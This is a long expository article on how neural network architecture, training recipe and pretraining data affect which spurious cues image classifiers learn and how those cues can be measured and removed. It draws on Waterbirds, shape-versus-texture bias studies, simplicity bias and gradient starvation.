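# Does a model's architecture change which spurious cues it learns and how easily they can be removed?

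## Spurious cues, architectures and what it means to edit a model

An optimisation procedure trains a neural network classifier by adjusting its numerical weights until its outputs match the labels on example inputs. The classifier can come to rely on any input feature that helps it match the labels, including features that have little to do with the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common at some hospitals than at others.

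The token is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in other cases where the model must also work. The core feature is the one that determines the label, here the signs of disease in the lung. In shortcut learning, a model solves the training task by using a spurious cue instead of the core feature. Networks differ greatly in design, size and pretraining, and anyone choosing one would like to know whether the choice affects which cues the model learns and how hard they are to remove.

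The vocabulary is less settled than these definitions suggest. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that separate research communities work on the same problem under different names and mostly cite their own members. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. In statistics, "spurious" means non-causal, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that machine learning researchers rarely apply that test. They instead consider whether a correlation is relevant to the task, holds on new data, resembles what a human would use, or does social harm. These tests can give different answers. For example, the moon's phase drives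 both tidal range and the brightness of the night, so the correlation between them is spurious in the statistical sense but still useful for prediction. Tidal range would not count as a spurious cue under the definition above, which concerns where a feature stops predicting.

### The Waterbirds example

Most work on the subject uses Waterbirds, a small artificial dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) to control the spurious cue exactly. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious cue. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background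 and 5% on the other.

Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, list their sizes:

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Validation images | Accuracy of a background-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 | 0% |
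| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 | 100% |

The training counts add up to 4,795, the total that Sagawa and colleagues report. They also fit the 5% rule, since 184 of 3,682 landbirds and 56 of 1,113 waterbirds have the wrong background.

Now take a classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water. It is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 training images, or 95.0%. On the other 240 images, the two minority groups, it is wrong every time. The average hides this completely, which is why researchers report worst-group accuracy: the accuracy on the combination of label and cue where the model does worst. If $a_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$ and $p_g$ is that group's share of the data, then

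$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g p_g\,a_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g a_g .$$

The background-only classifier has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A classifier that used only the bird and got 90% of every group right would have 90% accuracy on both measures.

The average also depends on how the groups are weighted. In the validation and test sets, Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds so that the rare groups have enough images to measure. A plain average over such a set gives the background-only classifier 50%. Sagawa and colleagues weight the test groups by their shares in the training set, which gives 95%. Both figures are correct, so two papers can report very different averages for the same model. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on the weights, but it rests on fewer images. In a validation group of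 133 images, a single image changes it by three quarters of a percentage point.

A low worst-group accuracy also does not prove that a model uses the background. A classifier that labels every image "landbird" does not use the background, yet it scores 77% on the training set and 0% on both waterbird groups. A gap in accuracy between birds of the same class on different backgrounds does reveal background reliance. Comparing these groups requires knowing the cue beforehand and labeling it in every test image.

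Standard training does nothing to discourage the shortcut. It minimises the average loss over the training set, which the papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM):

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ a penalty for wrong or unsure answers. Every image counts equally, so the 240 images with misleading backgrounds supply 5% of the terms, and the waterbirds on land just over 1%. A large network can also bring the loss close to zero in at least two ways, by recognising the birds or by using the background and memorising the 240 exceptions, and no term in the formula favours one over the other.

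### The other datasets

The second standard test is CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the label is blond or not blond and the cue is gender. The smallest of the four groups is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Unlike the cue in Waterbirds, gender cannot solve the task alone. A rule that called every woman blond and every man not blond would be right on only 55% of the training images, because three quarters of the women are not blond. But 98% of the men are not blond, so being a man is still strong evidence against being blond.

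Several other datasets recur:

- MultiNLI asks whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or neither; the cue is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, and 76% of the training pairs with such a word are contradictions, against a third of all pairs.
- CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic, and the cue is a mention of gender, sexual orientation, race or religion, which goes with about twice the rate of toxic labels.
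- FMoW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use, with the region of the world as the cue; its groups are whole regions, and Europe has more than twenty times as many training images as Africa.
- CXR-14 contains chest X-rays, and the task is to find a collapsed lung, with the tube that doctors insert to treat it as the cue.
- MetaShift, in the version that Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, use, asks for cat or dog in indoor and outdoor scenes.

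Waterbirds has some wrong labels, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes tests on a corrected version.

### How the three kinds of network process an image

A network receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Architectures differ in how they combine these numbers.

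A multilayer perceptron (MLP), or fully connected network, is the simplest design. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every one of the 150,528 numbers by its own weight, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs. A first layer of 1,000 units needs about 150 million weights. The design does not encode which pixels are neighbours, so an MLP would learn equally well if someone scrambled the pixels of all the images in the same way. It also has to learn separately what a beak looks like in each part of the picture.

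A convolutional neural network (CNN) uses small filters instead. A typical filter covers three by three pixels and has 27 weights. The network applies it at every position in the image to map where the filter's pattern occurs, and later layers apply further filters to these maps. Each layer widens the area of the image that feeds into a single value, so early layers respond to edges and patches of texture, while later ones can respond to a wing. Many CNNs, including the ResNet-50 usually chosen for Waterbirds, average the last maps over all positions, which discards most of the information about where a pattern occurred.

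A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches, commonly 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. It turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a code for the patch's position. In every layer, an operation called attention computes how relevant the other patches are to each patch and adds a mixture of their vectors, weighted by relevance, to that patch's own. The first layer can therefore combine information from a patch of feathers and a patch of water at the far edge of the picture, while a CNN would need many layers to connect the two. Language models such as BERT also use attention, with pieces of words in place of patches.

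A toy task from Geirhos and colleagues shows why such differences could matter for shortcuts. In their training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners, so position predicts the label as well as shape does. A small fully connected network sorts the images by position and fails once the shapes move. They point out that a convolutional network could not take this shortcut, because its design makes position hard to use. Few real cues correspond so closely to one property of a design. For example, filters that ignore position don't stop a network from relying on water, which looks much the same anywhere in the picture.

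Whatever the architecture, researchers rarely start from random weights. They first train the network on a large general dataset (pretraining), then continue training it on the smaller dataset for the task (fine-tuning). For images, the general dataset is usually ImageNet, either the version with about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories or the larger one with about 14 million in about 22,000.

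A network prepared in this way has two parts. The feature extractor turns an image into a vector of internal features, and the final linear layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of those features. In a ResNet-50 with two classes, the final layer has about 4,000 weights and the feature extractor has more than 23 million.

### Four things that go by the name of architecture

Claims that one architecture is more robust than another often mix up several differences. Suppose someone fine-tunes two networks on Waterbirds: a ResNet-50 with 25 million weights, pretrained on the smaller ImageNet, and a large ViT with 300 million, pretrained on the bigger one. If the ViT has the higher worst-group accuracy, there are at least four candidate explanations:

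- the design, meaning the kinds of layers and how they connect, which is what "architecture" means in the strict sense used from here on;
- the size, since the ViT has twelve times as many weights;
- the training recipe, meaning the augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and flips), regularisation (penalties that hold the weights down), schedule and optimiser settings;
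- the pretraining data.

In this example, the pretraining data alone could explain the result. Izmailov and colleagues note that the larger ImageNet dataset includes many of the bird types in Waterbirds as categories, so a network pretrained on it may already be able to tell them apart.

All four contribute to a network's inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. For example, a network might learn to recognise the birds rather than read the background and memorise the exceptions. Geirhos and colleagues divide the sources of this bias somewhat differently, into architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation, and they considered the interactions between training method and architecture poorly understood. These interactions make it hard to compare architectures fairly, because a training recipe that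 suits CNNs may handicap ViTs. Izmailov and colleagues used common default settings and warn that these suited some of their ViTs badly.

### Using a cue and removing it

Two models can make the same errors because of a spurious cue but differ in how easily their reliance on it can be removed. Suppose two networks both fail on every waterbird on land, so their worst-group accuracies are identical. In network A, the internal features describe the bird accurately, but the final layer gives nearly all its weight to the features for the background. In network B, the features hardly describe the bird at all. A new final layer could repair A but would do little for B. An architecture could therefore, in principle, make reliance on spurious cues more likely and also easier to undo.

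Editability is how much a trained model's reliance on a cue can be reduced without retraining the whole network or harming its other abilities. This definition excludes methods that change the training objective from the start, such as group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss on the worst-performing group instead of the average loss.

Last-layer retraining freezes the feature extractor and fits a new final linear layer on data in which the cue no longer predicts the label. The best-known version, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), uses a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group.

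A concept direction is a direction in the space of a network's feature vectors that represents a cue. Researchers find it using examples with and without the cue. They can then subtract the component along this direction from each image's features, or train the network further with a penalty for sensitivity to it.

Either edit can cause collateral damage, meaning the model loses legitimate ability along with the cue. In CXR-14, for example, the tube does indicate that a patient has had a collapsed lung, so a model that ignored it would lose valid evidence. Izmailov and colleagues therefore do not try to remove this cue on that dataset, and aim for a model that also works on patients who have no tube yet.

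## How to measure which cue a model uses

Whether a ViT appears to rely less on spurious cues than a CNN can depend on the test, partly because "the model uses the background" can mean three things. The model may follow the background when the background and the bird suggest different labels (preference). It may lose accuracy on ordinary photographs when the background is removed (reliance). Or its internal features may simply contain information about the background (presence).

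### Preference, reliance and presence

A toy classifier for Waterbirds shows how far these can diverge. Let $b$ be +1 for water and −1 for land, let $c$ be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and suppose the classifier answers "waterbird" whenever the score

$$s = 2b + c$$

is positive. When the two cues disagree the background always wins, because its weight is larger. The classifier's preference for the background is therefore 100%, and it gives the same answers as the background-only classifier, with its 95% average accuracy and 0% in the worst group.

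Blanking out every background sets $b = 0$, so the score is just $c$ and accuracy rises to 100%. If the bird is blanked out instead, accuracy stays at 95%. Measured by the drop in accuracy, this classifier relies on neither cue, since each can substitute for the other. If its features also included the brightness of the photograph, with a weight of zero, a second linear classifier could recover brightness from those features perfectly, although brightness never affects an answer.

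Researchers mostly use four tests:

| Test | Procedure | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Show images in which two cues indicate different classes | Which cue wins | How well the model recognises either cue |
| Suppression | Weaken one cue and keep the label | Accuracy lost without that cue | Cues that have a substitute; damage from the alteration itself |
| Worst-group accuracy | Score each combination of label and cue separately | Errors where the cue misleads | Cues that nobody has labelled; the cause of a low score |
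| Decodability | Fit a linear classifier to the frozen features | Whether the information is present in a simple form | Whether any answer depends on it |

Decodability also needs a baseline, because even a network with random weights preserves some information about the image. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) compares networks before and after training on tasks with one useful feature and others unrelated to the label. Training made the useful feature easier to decode and the unrelated ones harder. In AlexNet, an early CNN, the unrelated features were still decodable at the last convolutional layer and became less so over the layers after it.

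### Cue conflict and the texture-bias claim

The longest-running dispute over these tests is about shape and texture. Texture can act like a spurious cue, because a model can use it to solve the training task and then fail on sketches or other images where the usual texture is missing. But unlike a hospital's metal token, texture is a real property of the object, as elephant skin is of an elephant.

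*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compares how much people and CNNs rely on shape and texture. The researchers took 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 images of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, bottle and elephant. All four CNNs in the study classified every source image correctly. The researchers then used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 combinations such as a cat with elephant skin. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The networks classified the same images.

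If $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

People scored 96%. AlexNet scored 43%, GoogLeNet 31%, ResNet-50 22% and VGG-16 17%.

In the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the texture bias in these figures came from the ImageNet data and not from the design of CNNs. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias was 81%, although the architecture had not changed. They also tested BagNets, modified ResNets that can only use small patches of an image. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the correct class among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet images, compared with 93% for a full ResNet-50. On the repainted images, the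 BagNet's score was 10%. Small patches are enough to classify most ordinary ImageNet images by this measure, so training on them gives a network little incentive to learn overall shape.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared several possible causes of texture bias using the same images. Augmentation had by far the largest effect. A ResNet-50 trained with the usual random crops had a shape bias of 19.5%. Adding colour distortion, blur and noise, along with less aggressive cropping and longer training, raised it to 62.2% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 71.1%. They attribute the effect of cropping to the small size of some crops, which can cover as little as 8% of an image and often remove the object's outline but leave its surface.

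Architecture made less difference. A ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 23.2%, and a version with local attention in place of every convolution, trained with the same hyperparameters, had a shape bias of 20.2%. AlexNet's shape bias was 8 to 16 percentage points higher than ResNet-50's under each of the three training objectives tested on both.

Shape bias also depended on the training objective, ranging from 14% to 37% among the unsupervised ResNet-50s. The highest value came from SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar features to differently altered copies of an image. Supervised training with the same alterations reached 40%, so the alterations, rather than its objective, probably account for most of SimCLR's advantage.

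Hermann and colleagues also fitted linear classifiers to the frozen features of texture-biased networks. One ResNet-50 gave the shape's category for only 16% of the cue-conflict images, but a linear classifier on its last feature maps identified the shape in 66% of them (chance was 6%). In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, shape was easier to decode than texture (78% against 66%), even though AlexNet also classified mostly by texture. A cue can therefore be easy to decode from a network that mostly classifies by another. Where decodability is measured also matters for repairing a model with a new final layer, because the final layer of a ResNet-50 receives the averaged feature maps, and shape was less decodable after the averaging than before it.

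### Three objections to the cue-conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict images were never a fair contest:

- The texture cue contains more than texture. Style transfer also copies colours and fragments of outline, so a "chair texture" can include recognisable parts of chairs.
- The texture covers the entire picture, background included, while the shape occupies only part of it. CNNs combine evidence from all positions, which gives the texture class a stronger signal.
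- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, and this may have steered them towards shape.

The point about icons can only affect the human score, but the one about backgrounds could affect the networks' scores. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested this by masking the texture outside the object's outline and re-scoring 86 models. Shape bias rose substantially across the models, by about as much as training on repainted images raises it, even though no model's weights had changed. At least part of the original texture bias therefore reflects how much of each picture the texture filled.

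Burgert and colleagues also object, more basically, that a conflict test measures which cue a model prefers, but people read it as showing which cue the model relies on. They measured reliance by weakening one cue at a time in 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the squares. They disrupted local shape the same way but with a 6 by 6 grid, whose squares are about 37 pixels wide, so that parts of objects break up as well. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names or a "not clear" button.

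The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs. The last column shows whether training included CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a rectangle from one training image into another.

| Model | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour | Weights (millions) | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 | – | – |
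| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 | 26 | no |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 | 26 | yes |
| ConvNeXt | 94 | 61 | 91 | 96 | 29 | yes |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 | 29 | yes |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 | 30 | no |
| EfficientNetV2 | 93 | 42 | 90 | 96 | 24 | no |
| MobileNetV3 | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 | 5 | no |
| ConvMixer | 92 | 44 | 82 | 89 | 21 | yes |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 | 87 | yes |
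| DeiT | 94 | 73 | 93 | 97 | 87 | yes |
| Swin | 92 | 71 | 91 | 94 | 88 | yes |
| CLIP's ViT | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 | 87 | yes |

ViT, DeiT, Swin and CLIP's ViT are transformers, and CLIP's learned by matching 400 million images to their captions. The remaining models are convolutional.

The standard ResNet-50 keeps 80% of its accuracy when texture is suppressed but only 28% when local shape is. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape. But the two alterations differ in strength, which weakens the comparison. By the researchers' measurements, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A filter that removed more texture would presumably have lowered accuracy more. The 16 broad categories also make the task easy. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, local shape still matters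 more, but texture matters a good deal, since the average class kept 62% of its accuracy with texture suppressed and 24% with local shape suppressed.

Comparisons between models on the same altered images avoid this mismatch and are more informative about architecture. The clearest is between the two ResNet-50s, which share the same design. A modern training recipe raises accuracy on images without local shape from 28% to 62%. The ViT scores 64%, barely more than the modern ResNet-50, despite having more than three times as many weights and extra pretraining on the larger ImageNet. Someone who compared the ViT only with the standard ResNet-50 would see a gap of 36 percentage points and might attribute it to attention.

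EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two CNNs designed to need little computation, keep 24% and 22% of their accuracy without local shape. Burgert and colleagues suggest that architecture or capacity may still play a part. Size could explain the result for MobileNetV3, which has 5 million weights, but not for EfficientNet, which has slightly more weights than ConvNeXt. The training recipe is a more likely explanation than architecture or capacity. In the training settings the researchers list, every model trained with CutMix keeps at least 44% of its accuracy without local shape, and every model trained without it keeps at most 42%. A network trained on pictures assembled from pieces may cope better with shuffled squares, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities between augmentations and test alterations may affect their results. EfficientNet was also trained on images of 456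 by 456 pixels but tested on images of 224 by 224, so its low score is compatible with an effect of design but does not establish one.

CLIP's near-human 76% also needs careful interpretation. DeiT and Swin are about the same size and reach 73% and 71% using no data beyond the smaller ImageNet. Captions may help, but DeiT and Swin close most of the gap between the standard ResNet-50 and CLIP without them.

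Several other choices affect the absolute numbers:

- An answer counted as correct only if the network gave the category a probability above 0.5. Accepting the most probable category instead lifts the standard ResNet-50 from 28% to 36%, the modern one from 62% to 67% and ConvNeXtV2 from 65% to 75%.
- Shuffling leaves visible lines between the squares. With an 8 by 8 grid, drawing only the lines on an otherwise intact picture cut the standard ResNet-50 to 54%, and the full shuffle cut it to 7%. For the modern ResNet-50 the figures were 55% and 34%, so the lines alone did most of the damage. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% with lines alone.
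- Most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, so they are unusually easy for that design.
- The appendix lists the same figures as plain accuracies, not as percentages of the original accuracy. If that label is the right one, EfficientNet's 24% becomes 28% and the standard ResNet-50's 28% becomes 29%.

According to the researchers, shape, texture and colour overlap in real images, so no filter can completely remove one without affecting the others.

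Researchers can also use the suppression method on images where style transfer is hard to use, such as medical scans and satellite images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on datasets of each type, with only random crops and flips as augmentation. Most of the medical models lost a lot of accuracy without colour, and the satellite models were the most sensitive to losing texture. A reliance profile measured on ImageNet is therefore a poor predictor of which cues the same architecture will use on skin lesions or farmland.

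### Scoring each cue separately

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a model recognises either cue, and better images would not fix this. A model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that recognises 80% and 20%. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, as part of a wider critique of the cue-conflict test. When they asked people to name both the shape and the texture in the test's original images, people got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. The human preference for shape may therefore come partly from people being unable to make out the texture.

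They also object to the scoring. An ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 classes, but the usual procedure discards every class outside the 16 categories before taking the network's answer. For the CNNs they tested, this raised average accuracy on the shape from 4% to 20%, and on the texture from 21% to 30%. Many of the "shape decisions" in the literature are therefore not the answers the network would have given with all 1,000 classes available. However, the procedure changed a standard ResNet-50's shape bias by only a few percentage points, so the objection casts more doubt on what the score means than on its numerical value for that model.

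Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue by itself. It has ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, which appear as white contours on black, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries, which appear as rearranged patches from inside the object. The score for each cue is the mean reciprocal rank of the correct class among all 1,000:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i},$$

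where $r_i$ is the position of the correct class in the network's ranking for image $i$. A network that always ranks the correct class first scores 1, and one that always ranks it second scores 0.5.

Scoring shape and texture separately changes how training recipes compare. A modern recipe barely changes a ResNet-50's shape bias on the cue-conflict images, from 22% to 21%, but it raises shape sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.83 and texture sensitivity from 0.57 to 0.67. Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show that the network has improved on both. Adversarial training exposes a network to small perturbations designed to make it fail. In its strongest form, it raises shape bias to 74% but lowers shape sensitivity to 0.43 and texture sensitivity to 0.50.

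Differences in training recipe can again look like effects of architecture. ViT-B, the base-sized ViT, has a shape sensitivity of 0.72, between the ordinary ResNet-50 at 0.56 and the modern one at 0.83. Kim and colleagues avoid direct comparisons between CNNs and transformers for this reason. Among CNNs trained with the same simple cropping, they find that shape sensitivity rises with the receptive field, the area of the picture that can influence a single unit, with a rank correlation of 0.94. This looks like an effect of design, but networks with larger receptive fields tend to differ in other ways too, such as depth, and the researchers do not claim that the correlation is causal.

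One weakness of REFINED-BIAS is that its white contours look nothing like the photographs the networks trained on, so a network that uses contours in photographs may still fail on these drawings. Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer partly to avoid that problem. Kim and colleagues respond that CNNs do much better on their images, with an average accuracy of 46% on shapes and 63% on textures, than on the cue-conflict set. Their main evidence that the benchmark works is that it gives the results they expected, such as a stronger preference for shape after training methods meant to encourage it. Those differences disappeared when they used less distinctive categories. They also report that the measure of Burgert and colleagues doesn't show the expected shift. This is not necessarily a fault, because that measure tests how much accuracy a network loses when a cue is missing, which can stay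 the same even if the network's preference changes.

### Recognising an arrangement of parts

None of these tests establishes whether a model can combine distant parts into a whole. Burgert and colleagues found that people kept 97% of their accuracy after a 3 by 3 shuffle, even though people can see overall shape. They can usually name an animal from its parts, so they seldom need the arrangement.

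Doshi and colleagues built images that can be classified correctly only by using the arrangement of their parts. They used an image generator to produce sets of 16 square patches that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. The test has 72 of these pairs, drawn from nine categories, and a model gets credit only if it classifies both animals in a pair correctly. Random guessing would succeed on about one pair in 81. BagNets, which cannot relate distant patches, solved between one and four of the 72 pairs.

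The standard ResNet-50 solved 12 of the 72. A ViT-B/16, a base-sized ViT with 16-pixel patches, solved 17 after supervised training. SigLIP's version of ViT-B/16, which learned from images and captions, solved 56. The two ViTs have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, 76% and 75%. Both can relate any patch to any other from the first layer, but a model does not necessarily learn to use that ability. The comparison does not isolate the effect of captions, because the models also differ in training data and SigLIP classified images by matching them to category names instead of using a trained classification layer.

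Training on repainted images and adversarial training both raised shape bias but hardly changed the anagram score. These methods seem to make a network less responsive to texture without teaching it much about how parts are arranged. The test includes only synthetic pictures in a single style. Each pair is worth 1.4 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

### Choosing a test

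The direct way to test whether a known cue will mislead a model in use is to measure worst-group accuracy on images from that use and compare it with accuracy on other groups of the same class, because this measures the model's actual errors. On Waterbirds, this is also a conflict test, with the advantage that the bird and the background come from photographs.

Suppression is suited to measuring how much performance a model will lose when a cue is absent, for example when images from a different scanner lack a colour cue. It needs at least two ways of removing the cue and a control for the artefacts each one introduces. If two cues may substitute for each other, as in the toy classifier, the tester should also remove both together. Cue conflict is most useful for comparing one model before and after a change in training, provided the tester reports the shape and texture matches separately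 and not just their ratio.

When planning a repair, decodability is worth testing before fitting a new final layer, to check that the core feature can be decoded from that layer's inputs. If the spurious cue can be decoded from them too, that is not a cause for concern, because a model can represent a cue without using it.

A comparison of architectures needs to use the same training recipe and pretraining data for each. It also needs to test the cue in question, because general scores are poor predictors of reliance on a particular cue. Across their 86 models, Doshi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between shape bias and a separate measure of how much a model relies on the object rather than its background. The anagram score's correlation with that measure was 0.76. A model with a high shape bias may therefore still rely on the background, such as the water behind a bird.

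## Which cue a network prefers, and what in its design decides it

Training data often contain several cues that would each suffice for the task, and a network usually relies on some far more than others. Much of the research on this preference concerns simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to prefer simple functions of the input, and therefore features that are simple to compute. To predict which cue a network will prefer, researchers need a definition of "simple" that doesn't depend on what networks learn. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work had no general definition of a feature, so it used partly artificial data, where the features are known by construction.

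### Linear features, slabs and joined images

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built a dataset for *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* in which each input is a list of numbers, and each number, or feature, predicts the label on its own. In a linear feature, positive examples have values between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut at zero separates them. In a slab feature, the two classes occupy alternating intervals, so five intervals need four cuts and seven need six. A feature that needs fewer cuts counts as simpler.

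To find out which feature a trained network uses, the researchers randomised one feature at a time and left everything else unchanged. They replaced the feature's values with values from other examples, so that it no longer carried any information about the label. If accuracy falls to 50%, the network depends entirely on that feature, and if accuracy doesn't change, the network ignores it.

Randomising a cue is a harsher test than blanking it out. The toy classifier that weights the background twice as heavily as the bird gets every image right when the background is blank. Randomising the background, with land and water equally common, cuts its accuracy to 50%, because the wrong background outweighs the bird half the time. Randomising the bird would leave every answer unchanged even though the bird affects the score, so Shah and colleagues also compared the scores before and after randomising.

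In experiments on data with one linear feature and many five-interval slabs, MLPs, CNNs and GRUs (recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time) all relied on the linear feature alone. Randomising every slab at once had no effect on their predictions. A wide MLP also relied only on the linear feature when the data had 249 slabs. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

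The image version stacks a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. One class pairs zeros with cars, and the other pairs ones with trucks. Either half is nearly enough to identify the class, and GoogLeNet reached 95.4% on the photographs alone. But when both halves were present, all four CNNs tested (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) used only the digit.

A network can prefer a simpler cue even when it is less accurate. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear feature so that it could predict only 95% of labels, while each seven-interval slab still predicted all of them. MLPs with one or two hidden layers used the noisy feature and scored about 95% on test data. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they must have fitted most of the exceptions, presumably by memorising them, without learning the slabs. Tuning the learning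 rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

These experiments give little reason to think that architecture matters, because every design relied on the same cue. But they would not reveal a moderate difference between architectures, because a digit is so much simpler than a photograph of a truck. The main experiments also include no transformers.

### Gradient starvation

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) offers a mechanism to explain why the other features stay unused, however long training continues. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones.

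Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, let $f(x)$ be the network's score, and let $m = y f(x)$ be the margin, which is positive when the answer is right and grows with confidence. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ for two classes. The influence of an example on the next update is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

Starvation then proceeds in four steps:

1. At the start all margins are near zero, and every example has an influence of about 0.5.
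2. The network picks up the fastest feature first, which raises the margin of every example where that feature points to the right class.
3. The influence of those examples collapses. It is 0.047 at a margin of 3 and 0.007 at a margin of 5.
4. A slower feature in the same examples now receives almost no further updates, although it may predict the label just as well.

A small calculation illustrates how a feature gets ahead in the first place. Suppose a linear model computes $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The spurious cue is $x_1 = 3y$ and the core feature is $x_2 = y$, so both predict the label perfectly but the cue has three times the amplitude. Both weights start at zero. After one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$,

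$$w_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 3\,\eta = 1.5\,\eta, \qquad w_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1\,\eta = 0.5\,\eta ,$$

and the contributions to the score are

$$w_1x_1 = 4.5\,\eta\,y, \qquad w_2x_2 = 0.5\,\eta\,y .$$

The cue contributes nine times as much as the core feature because amplitude counts twice, once in the weight update and again when the weight multiplies the feature. When the margin reaches 5, the cue supplies 4.5 of it and the core feature 0.5. If the cue then pointed the wrong way on a new image, the margin would be −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, and the network would confidently choose the wrong label. These numbers are only an illustration, but feature strength also appears squared in the equations of *Gradient Starvation*.

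In a linear model, this advantage may not last. Suppose the cue is wrong in 5% of the training examples. The model soon misclassifies those examples, which gives them more influence on training than the rest. Because the model has only one weight per feature, it can get them right only by shifting weight to the core feature. Shah and colleagues cite a result that gradient descent on linearly separable data eventually approaches the classifier with the largest margin, which in this example gives the cue no weight. A non-linear network can instead fit the misclassified examples separately, as the MLPs with the noisy linear feature seem to have done.

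*Gradient Starvation* proves that when two features are coupled and one is stronger, strengthening that one further reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The proof covers networks so wide that their output is approximately a linear function of their weights. Its "features" are directions computed from the network and the data together, and they need not correspond to recognizable things such as a bird or a background.

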